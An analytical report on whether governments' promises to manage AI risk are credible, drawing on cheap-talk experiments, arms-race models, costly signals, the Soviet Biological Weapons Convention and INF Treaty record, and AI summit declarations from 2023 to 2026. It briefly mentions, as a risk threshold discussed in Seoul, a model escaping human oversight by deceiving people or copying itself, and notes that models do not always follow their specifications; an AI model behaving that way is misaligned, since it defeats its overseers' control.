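Charness tested the argument on 252 people in Barcelona, most of them students. They played ten rounds in pairs that changed at random, and in most sessions one player in each pair first sent the other a written message showing which move they intended to make. Without messages, both players cooperated in 16% of stag hunts. When the sender wrote the message before choosing a move, both cooperated in 86%. When everyone knew that the sender had chosen a move before writing the message, the figure fell to 38%, which was not significantly different from the rate without messages under the most conservative statistical test.

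Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check whether people were keeping their word out of habit. Senders promised to cooperate 71 times out of 90 and kept seven of those promises. The promises deceived few receivers, since only six cooperated in reply.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton 1997; journal version 2001) reports a less encouraging result. In the experiment, 160 volunteers in Manchester played by computer against a different opponent in each of ten rounds, with both players announcing their intentions at the same time. In one game, the safe move paid 800 points whatever the opponent did, so a player who intended to make it had no reason to lie. Pairs who had both announced cooperation went through with it 137 times out of 148. In a game with Aumann's problem, the safe move paid 900 if the opponent cooperated and 700 if not. Pairs who had both announced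 cooperation in that game went through with it only 32 times out of 130. Even so, messages raised the share of rounds in which both players cooperated from 5.5% to 18.5%.

Charness repeated the Manchester game in Barcelona with a single written message, and both players cooperated 84% of the time. The payoffs therefore do not explain the gap between the two cities. It could be due to having one sender instead of two, paper instead of computers, or different participants, and Charness draws no firm conclusion.

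In most of these games, a player needed to be 67% to 88% sure the other would cooperate before cooperating made sense, which is similar to the worked example with L at 200. Otherwise the games are only loosely comparable to dealings between governments, because students playing anonymously for small sums have no voters, spies or reputations to consider. But rival governments usually both make promises, as in Manchester, and often already have programmes under way, so the 86% probably overstates what their promises can achieve.

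### Talk before an arms race

In these experiments everyone knew the payoffs, but a government has to guess how much its rival wants to race. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model this uncertainty in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. Two players each decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A player that stays unarmed while its rival builds loses d. Each player has its own cost of building, c, which only it knows. Being the only one to build brings a benefit of μ. A player whose c is below μ builds whatever its rival does.

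A few such players can be enough to make everyone arm. Suppose that c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, that d is 12 and that μ is 0.5. Then 5% of players always build. A player that sees a 5% chance of facing an armed rival builds if its own cost is below 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 12, or about 1.08. That raises the share that build to nearly 11%, which frightens others into building, and by the tenth step everyone does. If $F(c)$ is the chance that a player's cost is below $c$, the fear spreads to all players whenever

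$$F(c)\,d\ge c$$

for every possible cost. An arms race is then certain, although 95% of the players would rather that neither side built.

Each player can now call itself a dove or a hawk before deciding. It is still an equilibrium for the players to ignore these labels, but Baliga and Sjöström find another in which the labels are informative. With the same invented numbers, their formulas divide the players as follows.

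| Player | Share | What it calls itself | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (low cost of building) | 21% | Dove | Always builds |
| Fairly tough | 15% | Hawk | Builds unless the rival is also a hawk |
| Normal (high cost of building) | 64% | Dove | Builds unless the rival is also a dove |

The very tough players want an unarmed rival, so they pose as doves. The fairly tough ones care most about not misjudging the rival, so they call themselves hawks. This often sets off an arms race, but it never leaves them unarmed against an armed opponent. The chance that neither side builds rises from zero to about 43%, and would rise to about 85% if only one player in a thousand always built.

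Talk can make staying unarmed less risky without exposing the very tough players. They make up about a quarter of the players who call themselves doves, slightly more than their share of all players. But the fairly tough players now call themselves hawks, so the chance that a dove will build is low enough for a normal player to risk staying unarmed. This works only if some players are willing to call themselves hawks. If every government says that it is managing the risk of AI, the statement does not distinguish any of them. Talk also does not help in a prisoner's dilemma.

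### Costly signals

A careful state can better distinguish itself from careless ones by backing its promise with a costly signal. This is a statement or act that would demand too much of someone who did not mean it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
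| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing checks on AI systems, or accounts of how data centres use their AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At once, but its later actions can offset them | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

The cost needed depends on what a dishonest state could gain. In the worked example, suppose that the rival will be careful if it believes the promise and fast if it does not. An honest state with L at 300 gains 70 by persuading the rival, because both are then careful instead of fast. A state with L at 100 that plans to go fast gains only 40.7, so only the honest state would accept a sunk cost of 50. That cost is half the value of winning the race, which is 100. If the dishonest state valued winning at more than about 182, it would gain more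 than 70 from the deception, and any sunk cost large enough to deter it would also deter the honest state.

Tying hands requires less sacrifice. With L at 100, a penalty of just over 10.7 for going fast would remove the race incentive and make the promise self-committing. If both states faced the penalty, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, and a state that kept its word would never incur the penalty. But someone would have to notice a breach and impose the penalty. The penalty would also have to grow with what a state gains by going fast. If a state that went fast alone won 99% of the time instead of 90%, the penalty would have to exceed about 18.

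*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival. A promise about how a state will use AI is different from a promise to develop it safely, but it raises the same credibility problems. Patell and Guest are doubtful about sunk and installment costs, because an aggressive state has the most to gain from being trusted and would bear them too. Tying hands could fail because a state with overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation abroad, and its voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary. Even a sincere promise may not last, because the next president may have different aims and power may change what a government wants.

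Their paper finds reducible costs more promising. The United States could place assets in escrow, recovering them if it kept its word and forfeiting them if it did not. This would be a material penalty instead of a reputational one, though it might still be small compared with the gains from breaking the promise. The idea also has little precedent.

The most ambitious option is to make the promise impossible to break, for example by building AI systems that cannot design certain weapons or that refuse to. Developers cannot yet make models refuse requests reliably. A rival would also have to confirm that the known systems had these limits and that no secret system lacked them. The limits would have to persist when AI systems help build their successors. A more modest step would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers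 want an AI system to behave. This would signal an intention but guarantee nothing, because developers can rewrite the documents and models do not always follow them.

These objections concern the hardest case, in which rivals are sure both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it would like to abuse it. Patell and Guest think that several weak measures together might be enough if rivals are unsure of either point.

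A government also has limited control over the signals its country sends because, as CSET notes, AI companies' interests may conflict with those of their home states. A company's announcement of a faster model can undercut an official promise of caution. Foreign officials may also misread a signal if they lack the background to judge it.

### Voluntary commitments with penalties

Penalties can come from outside government. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) simulates a population of AI developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever does best. Safe development is slower and costs more. Before each race, a developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that breaks its commitment risks a punishment that slows it down, but one that openly declines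 to commit is not punished.

The results depend on the risk that unsafe development ends in disaster. When unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, the basic model has three regions:

- Below a risk of about 33%, unsafe development is better for everyone.
- Between 33% and 78%, safety would be better for everyone, but unsafe developers win out.
- Above 78%, safety wins out without help.

Commitments reduce unsafe behaviour in the middle region and leave developers free to go fast where the risk is low. Without commitments, punishing every unsafe developer also suppresses the low-risk work. But if punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat, developers that promise safety and then break the promise survive. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary promises need enforcement to work.

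The model leaves out harm to rivals, the feature that matters most between states. In the model, a disaster destroys only the gains of the developer that took the risk. The model also assumes that a cheat's partner or an institution can see the breach. A state could punish a rival by restricting its access to chips, which would slow the rival down much as punishment does in the model. But once the restrictions are in place, the threat of imposing them no longer gives the rival a reason to keep its promise.

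### Why a promise may lead to nothing

A government that promises to be careful and then does little may have been lying. It may also have been unable to act or have thought the danger smaller than its listeners did, or its promise may have been the first step in a slow process.

The Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935 is a clear precedent for an insincere promise. Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, but Baliga and Sjöström say Hitler never intended to comply. In 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, explained that Germany had hidden its goals from its enemies while it rearmed. Such admissions are rare and usually come too late to be useful. Earlier signs would be preparations to break the promise that began before the government made it, or a refusal to accept checks that would place little burden on an honest government. Continued racing does not prove bad faith,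 since a sincere state in a stag hunt also races if it does not trust its rival.

A government may be unable to keep its promise because it lacks money, legal powers or information about its companies. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before President Trump's second term, points out that the US agency responsible for tracking the illicit use of AI chips overseas had very little funding. A government in this position should leave a record of trying, such as a bill that the legislature rejected, a request for funds or an order that companies challenged in court. It should also have done what it could on its own, for instance in its rules for military AI. Inability is a weak excuse if the government never asked for the powers it says it lacks.

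Disagreement about the risk is harder to recognise. One government may think L is 100 while its rival thinks it is 300. The first government could then promise in good faith to manage the danger, take the modest precautions it considers sufficient, and look reckless to its rival. Han and colleagues note that nobody may know how risky a technology is until it is in wide use. Confidential assessments that match the government's public statements would support this explanation, as would a change of policy after a serious accident or a new scientific finding. If the government's experts privately described the danger as grave and it still did nothing, disagreement would not explain its behaviour.

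Talk can also lead to firmer commitments. Patell and Guest regard private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of cheap talk, but add that diplomacy creates the forums and relationships in which states can negotiate something stronger. Brundage suggests that rivals could share information a little at a time, each responding to the other as trust grows. He cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. If such a process is under way, later meetings should produce something new, such as a deadline, a budget, a technical working group or an exchange of data. A communiqué that repeats last year's wording is evidence against such a process. AI also leaves less time than nuclear arms control did, so even a sincere process could finish too late.

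The explanations can overlap. A sincere government may be unable to control a company that is not sincere, and a slow process may stall because a new government thinks the risk is small. All four also predict little action in the first few months, so judging whether a promise was empty requires evidence from a period long enough for an honest and capable government to have acted.

Five questions help to make that judgement, whether the promise comes from a state or a company:

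1. **What was the promise?** A limit with a date can be tested against events. Almost any conduct is consistent with a promise to take the risks seriously.
2. **Who could check it?** Brundage argues that outsiders need to know whether a developer's statements about its risks and safeguards are complete as well as accurate. A check that covers only what the promiser chooses to show leaves room for the rest.
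3. **What did it cost to make or break?** A cost separates honest promisers from dishonest ones only if it is large compared with the gain from deception.
4. **What did the promiser do that it would not have done anyway?** A company that delays a model because it is short of chips has given up nothing for safety, even if it calls the delay a precaution.
5. **What did it do meanwhile to get ahead?** A state can keep a narrow promise to the letter while it races in everything the promise leaves out.

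## The Soviet Union and two treaties, one without inspection and one with it

Two Soviet promises are old enough and well documented enough to judge by these questions. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in the world. In 1987 it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases, and then destroyed 1,846 missiles. Inspection is the obvious explanation for the difference, but the treaties also differ in other ways.

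### A ban without inspectors

The convention bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins, except in types and quantities that suit a peaceful purpose such as making vaccines. It also bans weapons designed to deliver them, and requires states to destroy what they already have or convert it to peaceful use. Research on defences remains legal, as Tuzmukhamedov (2021) notes in an introduction to the convention for the United Nations. Whether a laboratory is breaking the treaty may therefore depend on the purpose of its work, which outsiders cannot see. A state that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

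Britain's stricter original draft banned research and provided for on-site inspection. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that Moscow opposed the British proposal until 1971, and that the text it then negotiated with Washington contained neither provision. According to Cross (2021), American officials had doubted that the Soviet Union would accept any on-site checks. The United States also had little left to offer in exchange for them, because it had announced the end of its own offensive programme in November 1969, without waiting for a treaty.

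Other treaties of the period did include checks. International inspectors monitored compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the two superpowers used satellites and radar to monitor limits on each other's strategic nuclear weapons without entering each other's territory. Satellite photographs can show missile silos, but they cannot show whether a factory makes vaccines or biological weapons.

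### The programme behind the treaty

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of a biological weapons programme that dated from 1928. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971, because the records remain secret. On either account, Soviet leaders had decided to break their promise before they made it. This is the clearest evidence that the promise was insincere. Their refusal of inspection is much weaker evidence, because an honest government might also have had reasons to refuse.

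The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran parts of it, as did Biopreparat, a new organisation that claimed to do civilian work. Leitenberg adds that at least seven or eight factories stood in reserve. Together, these factories could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war with the United States.

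Biopreparat's cover was convincing because the Soviet Union had a real civilian biotechnology industry, which made medicines and food supplements. Biopreparat appeared to be part of that industry but reported to the military. Zilinskas explains that the programme was classified above even nuclear weapons because the treaty was about to make it illegal, and that very few officials knew of it.

### Sverdlovsk and the denials

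In April and May 1979, dozens of people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, and officials blamed contaminated meat. The true toll is uncertain, partly because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* gives 66 to 300 deaths.

The official explanation did not fit the evidence well. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* points out that people usually catch natural anthrax through the skin and rarely by eating infected meat, whereas the disease in Sverdlovsk was the inhaled form. Many of the sick worked at a ceramics factory near a military compound. Staff at the compound's anthrax plant had removed a clogged exhaust filter and not replaced it. In the early 1990s a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson traced where the victims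 had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound.

American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident, and the American and Soviet governments argued about it throughout the 1980s, but the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, gave the first detailed account of the programme after he defected to Britain in October 1989. The programme he described was about ten times as large as Western governments had suspected.

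Kremlin documents that Hoffman (2010) published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* show that in January 1990 the Soviet Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation, and exchanging some information with the United States. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict all earlier Soviet claims, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. In May the American and British ambassadors formally protested about the programme. In August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was still working from talking points that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

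Officials also misled one another. Hoffman describes how, the day after the protest, the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a "very selective" account of the programme. Leitenberg finds that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev, but also that Gorbachev knew an illegal programme existed when he denied it to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher. British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991, and the visits made them more suspicious.

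Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the convention. He promised to close it, and in September Russia agreed in a joint statement with the United States and Britain to open its military biological facilities. Talks on access broke down in 1996, and the three main military laboratories stayed closed. Zilinskas writes that Yeltsin tried to end the programme but the Ministry of Defence undermined him. Leitenberg, less charitably, writes that Yeltsin thought a decree would be enough, left the same officers in charge and lost interest. His promise may therefore have been sincere, unlike the one in 1972, but it gave other countries little assurance about the laboratories. After Vladimir Putin took over in 1999, Russia withdrew the admission and said that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

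### Why Moscow broke the convention

The motives are harder to establish than the violation. Russia has not released the relevant records, and the scientists who have spoken about the programme were too junior to know how the leadership made its decision. From what they and others have said, Zilinskas identifies six factors:

- The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme, whose supporters wanted to modernise it.
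- The civilian biotechnology industry could hide a larger one.
- Leading scientists wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which their country was far behind.
- The armed forces tended to copy new Western military technology.
- The General Staff, the military high command, thought that the balance of power favoured the United States and that biological weapons could help in a war with it or with China.
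- Moscow could probably keep the programme secret.

The third factor was largely domestic. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, reportedly said that its members would not pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." He may never have said this, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed considered him the programme's most influential advocate. He and his allies could argue that the United States would use genetic engineering for weapons if the Soviet Union did not.

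Distrust of the United States helped them. The US government destroyed its biological weapons between 1970 and 1972 in front of American and foreign journalists. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told scientists in the Soviet programme that the United States was still developing biological weapons, usually saying that it had moved the work to universities and private companies.

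American agencies may have encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they also used a double agent to claim that a secret offensive programme was continuing. Senior officials in Washington found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by mid-year.

Historians disagree about how much damage the deception did. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history suggests that it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He added that the Central Committee documents he obtained never mention it. But those documents date from 1986 onwards, so they are poor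 evidence about a decision made about 15 years earlier.

It is also unclear how many people in Moscow believed the Americans were cheating. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the US programme was over. He also notes that military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped the armed forces get money for new weapons. So some officials probably used the supposed American programme as an excuse.

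Soviet generals had a reason to want the weapons whether or not they believed the United States was cheating. If it was, the programme would keep the Soviet Union from falling behind, and if it wasn't, the programme would produce weapons that no other country was preparing to defend against. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which even a perfectly credible American promise would not have removed the generals' reason to want the weapons.

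In a stag hunt, Soviet distrust would have been decisive, and the United States could have done little about it. The American promise was true, and the US had backed it by destroying its weapons and letting Soviet officials visit former laboratories. But these steps could not rule out continued work at a university or company elsewhere in the country. Destroying weapons and opening laboratories is much less convincing if the rival can imagine a second programme it has not seen.

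### The missile treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* describes it as the first treaty under which the superpowers reduced their nuclear arsenals and made extensive use of on-site inspection. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

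Each side first gave the other data about its missiles and where it kept them. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the figures, watch the missiles being destroyed and confirm that bases had closed. They could also make a limited number of further visits at short notice. The Federation of American Scientists reports that US inspectors carried out 452 of these inspections, and that American escorts accompanied 270 foreign teams at US sites in the United States and western Europe. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that allied countries also had to consent to inspections, because many of the missiles were on their territory.

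Each side also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. According to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, American negotiators insisted on this because the Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two looked very similar from the outside, so the Americans wanted to check what left the factory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, which gave inspectors a physical difference to look for.

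The treaty provided for only 13 years of inspections, which ended in 2001. From 2013 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia repeatedly denied it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records the US claim that Russia went on to deploy several battalions with the missile. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Continued inspections might not have prevented the alleged violation, because inspectors mainly visited declared sites and Russia might have developed the missile elsewhere.

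### Whether inspection explains the difference

The Soviet Union signed the two treaties under different leaders. Leonid Brezhnev was in power when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. He reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country needed Western credit and technology for a while, but would continue "massive military programs". Gorbachev wanted to slow the arms race, and he had more reason to keep the treaty he signed.

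Yet Gorbachev's government was still running the biological programme while it destroyed its missiles. Politburo documents show that officials discussed the programme in November 1986, more than a year before he signed the INF Treaty. Gorbachev himself knew something about it by May 1990 at the latest. Under the same leader, the Soviet Union therefore kept the treaty that allowed inspection while breaking the one that did not. This is better evidence for the value of inspection than the contrast between 1972 and 1987, because a change of leader cannot explain the difference.

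The comparison still does not separate the effect of inspection from the effect of the type of weapon. Missiles are large, have few civilian uses and come from a small number of factories. A biological programme can share its buildings, equipment and staff with medicine, so inspectors may find plenty to worry about without finding proof, as happened on the visits of January 1991. Leitenberg reports that later American and European programmes to convert Biopreparat and agricultural facilities to civilian work gave foreigners enough access to confirm that the conversion was real. Inspection can evidently work in biology if the host cooperates, although such a host is less likely to be cheating.

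The same problem affects the INF Treaty. A government that intends to keep a promise has less to fear from inspectors, so inspection may have been partly a result of Moscow's intention to comply as well as a cause of its compliance. The direction of causation matters less to a rival deciding whether to trust a promise than to a historian, because Moscow's acceptance of inspectors in 1987 was informative about whether it would comply either way.

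A refusal to allow inspections is harder to interpret, because inspections can also burden an honest state. To get American and British inspectors into Russian facilities in the 1990s, President Clinton had to accept similar visits in the United States, and Russia asked to see two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. UnHerd (2022) quotes David Kelly, who led the Western delegation to Russia, as saying that the "intensely negative reaction" of Pfizer and then the industry's trade association contributed to the US decision in July 2001 to reject a draft verification protocol for the convention. The convention still has no formal means of verification.

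### Which treaty AI research resembles

Promises about AI research, like promises about biology, are harder to check than promises about missiles. The same staff and computers can do careful or reckless work, and most of the work takes place in private companies with valuable secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicts that inspectors of an AI treaty would face several problems familiar from nuclear arms control, including the need to protect sensitive information, to cover companies as well as governments, and to count items with both civilian and military uses across a whole country. Some of these problems are worse in biology, where they helped to prevent any inspection.

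Another difficulty is that there is nothing decisive to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently. No comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are studying how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

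The comparison with missiles is more useful for AI hardware, because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle count. Proposals for checking AI agreements often start with these chips. But counting them would not show much about whether a company was using them carefully. Even the Biological Weapons Convention has an advantage over a general promise to be careful, since an anthrax weapon is clear proof of a breach. A government that has promised to manage the risks of AI could break its promise by not doing the safety work.

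*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* also points out that governments give AI security a fairly low priority, so they probably won't accept checks as intrusive or expensive as those they accepted for nuclear weapons, though this could change if the danger becomes more pressing. They may also have less time to discover a breach. More than 17 years passed between the signing of the convention and Pasechnik's defection. Even a much slower acceleration than the 17-month one calculated earlier would leave little time to wait for a defector.

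## Declarations at international AI summits, 2023 to 2026

Governments held four large summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026, and three more on its military uses. Each produced a declaration, but none is legally binding or lets one state inspect another. They are weaker than even the Biological Weapons Convention, which at least made violations illegal. At the second summit, however, ministers promised to propose by a set deadline how much risk from AI is too much.

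### The promise to set thresholds

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI*, 28 countries took part, and the United States, China and the EU all agreed on the need for international action. In the Bletchley Declaration, they recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to identify shared risks and study them together. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak claimed that the participants had "both the political will and the capability to control this technology". The declaration shows only that they agreed AI could be dangerous, without agreeing on what any of them would do about it.

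In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they intended to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included a model that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. China sent a delegation but did not sign. At the same summit, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

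An agreed threshold would have made later promises much easier to judge, because a government that let a company release a model above a published threshold without the agreed safeguards would clearly have broken its promise.

The proposals for thresholds were due by February 2025, but the statement that governments signed in Paris contains no thresholds and no new date for them. The signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the resulting voluntary commitments, but wrote mostly about access to AI, jobs and energy use. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes a summit dominated by economic opportunity, where governments and companies announced 12-figure investments and the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety".

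In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI. It offers voluntary sharing of safety tools and good practice but does not return to thresholds.

| Summit | Undertaking on severe risk | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Identify shared risks and study them | Signed | Signed | Signed |
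| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Propose thresholds before the Paris summit | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Share tools and good practice | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The ministers in Seoul did not keep their promise, but they may have been sincere. They had fewer than nine months and had not put any organisation in charge of the work. The government changed in Britain in July 2024 and in the United States in January 2025, so the ministers who signed for those countries had left office by the time the proposals were due.

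The choice of France as host also mattered. Kraus points out that France had turned against strict rules well before Donald Trump's re-election. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU regulation of general-purpose models, which France had proposed 18 months earlier. During those 18 months, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, had warned that the EU's AI Act "could kill Mistral". France therefore had a company competing in the AI race when it hosted the summit at which other governments' safety proposals were due.

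After missing their first deadline, the governments neither set another nor reported any progress at the summits in Paris and New Delhi. Missing one deadline could have been a sign of slowness rather than insincerity. The governments may have been sincere when they made the promise in Seoul in May 2024, but by February 2026, 21 months later, they were no longer acting on it together.

### The safety institutes and shared research

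Governments did more between the summits than the declarations suggest. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, to test advanced models and study their risks. Japan, Canada and South Korea later said they would create their own. In autumn 2024 the United States announced an international network of institutes that also included Australia, France and the EU.

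Not all of this was due to the summits, since Britain announced £100 million in early 2023, months before Bletchley, for the taskforce that became its institute. The summits deserve more credit for the institutes that followed in other countries and for getting the institutes to work together. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Kraus found several institutes still collaborating on tests in August 2025. These tests gave governments some information beyond the companies' own reports. But Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that regulators mostly depend on what developers report or on voluntary access to their models. A company can therefore limit what an institute sees.

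The other lasting product is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. A large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarises the evidence on what AI can do and how it might cause harm, but does not recommend policies. In the worked example, a single government that doubts the danger is enough to start a race, so a report that both sides trust could do more to prevent a race than a promise from either.

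The two leading institutes have since changed their names and, to different degrees, their work. Soon after the Paris summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, though it continued its work on the most serious risks. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That task gives the institute a reason to resist the kind of agreement ministers discussed in Seoul.

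By October 2026 the US AI testing agency had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* says it still evaluates advanced models and helps to test them before release, and relays a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. The move could give them more influence, or make their findings less independent. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts CAISSI's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, although far more of the leading companies are American.

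Alongside the summits, the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel presented its first report. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the next chance to strengthen them would come in 2027 or 2028. The UN works by consensus, and Chatham House warns that this tends to reduce a text to what the least willing member will accept. The Dialogue gives countries without a frontier AI company a voice on risks they share, but it has no power over the countries that have one.

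### The military summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on the responsible military use of AI. Support from the United States and China for the summit declarations has fallen with each meeting.

| Summit | Countries endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
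| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The text from The Hague was a short call to use military AI responsibly. The one from Seoul was more specific, and included the need to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it, but two months later President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans and not AI should control the use of nuclear weapons. China therefore probably did not object to that principle. It may have disliked another part of the text, or preferred to make such a promise directly to the United States, which could make one in return.

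The United States had supported the first two texts and spent 2023 and 2024 promoting its own political declaration on military AI. It then declined to sign the 20 principles agreed in A Coruña, which Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed. Some attendees blamed other governments' hesitation on strained relations between the United States and Europe. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

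His explanation fits the incentives described earlier, but it does not fully account for the refusals. The A Coruña principles were not binding, so a government in a prisoner's dilemma could have signed them, hoped that its rivals would take them seriously, and carried on as before.

### Why refuse to sign something that costs nothing?

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris summit's statement, though it demanded very little of them. Their refusal is puzzling if signing had no drawbacks, because reckless governments should then have been as keen to sign as careful ones.

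Vance gave the American reasons in his speech, saying that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations" and calling for international rules that encourage the technology instead of strangling it. Britain objected on different grounds. Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) reports that the British government thought the text did not adequately address its concerns about national security and "global governance".

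Signing a declaration may be riskier for a government than it seems. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that governments use language agreed in international forums as a reference point when they regulate at home. The Trump administration had reason to worry about this, because most of the leading companies are American and foreign regulators can fine them. Kraus notes that one penalty under EU data protection law had reached $1.3 billion. A sentence in favour of international oversight could eventually help a foreign government restrict an American company. The declaration therefore has consequences for a signatory, but they come from what other states might do with the text rather than from any duty it imposes.

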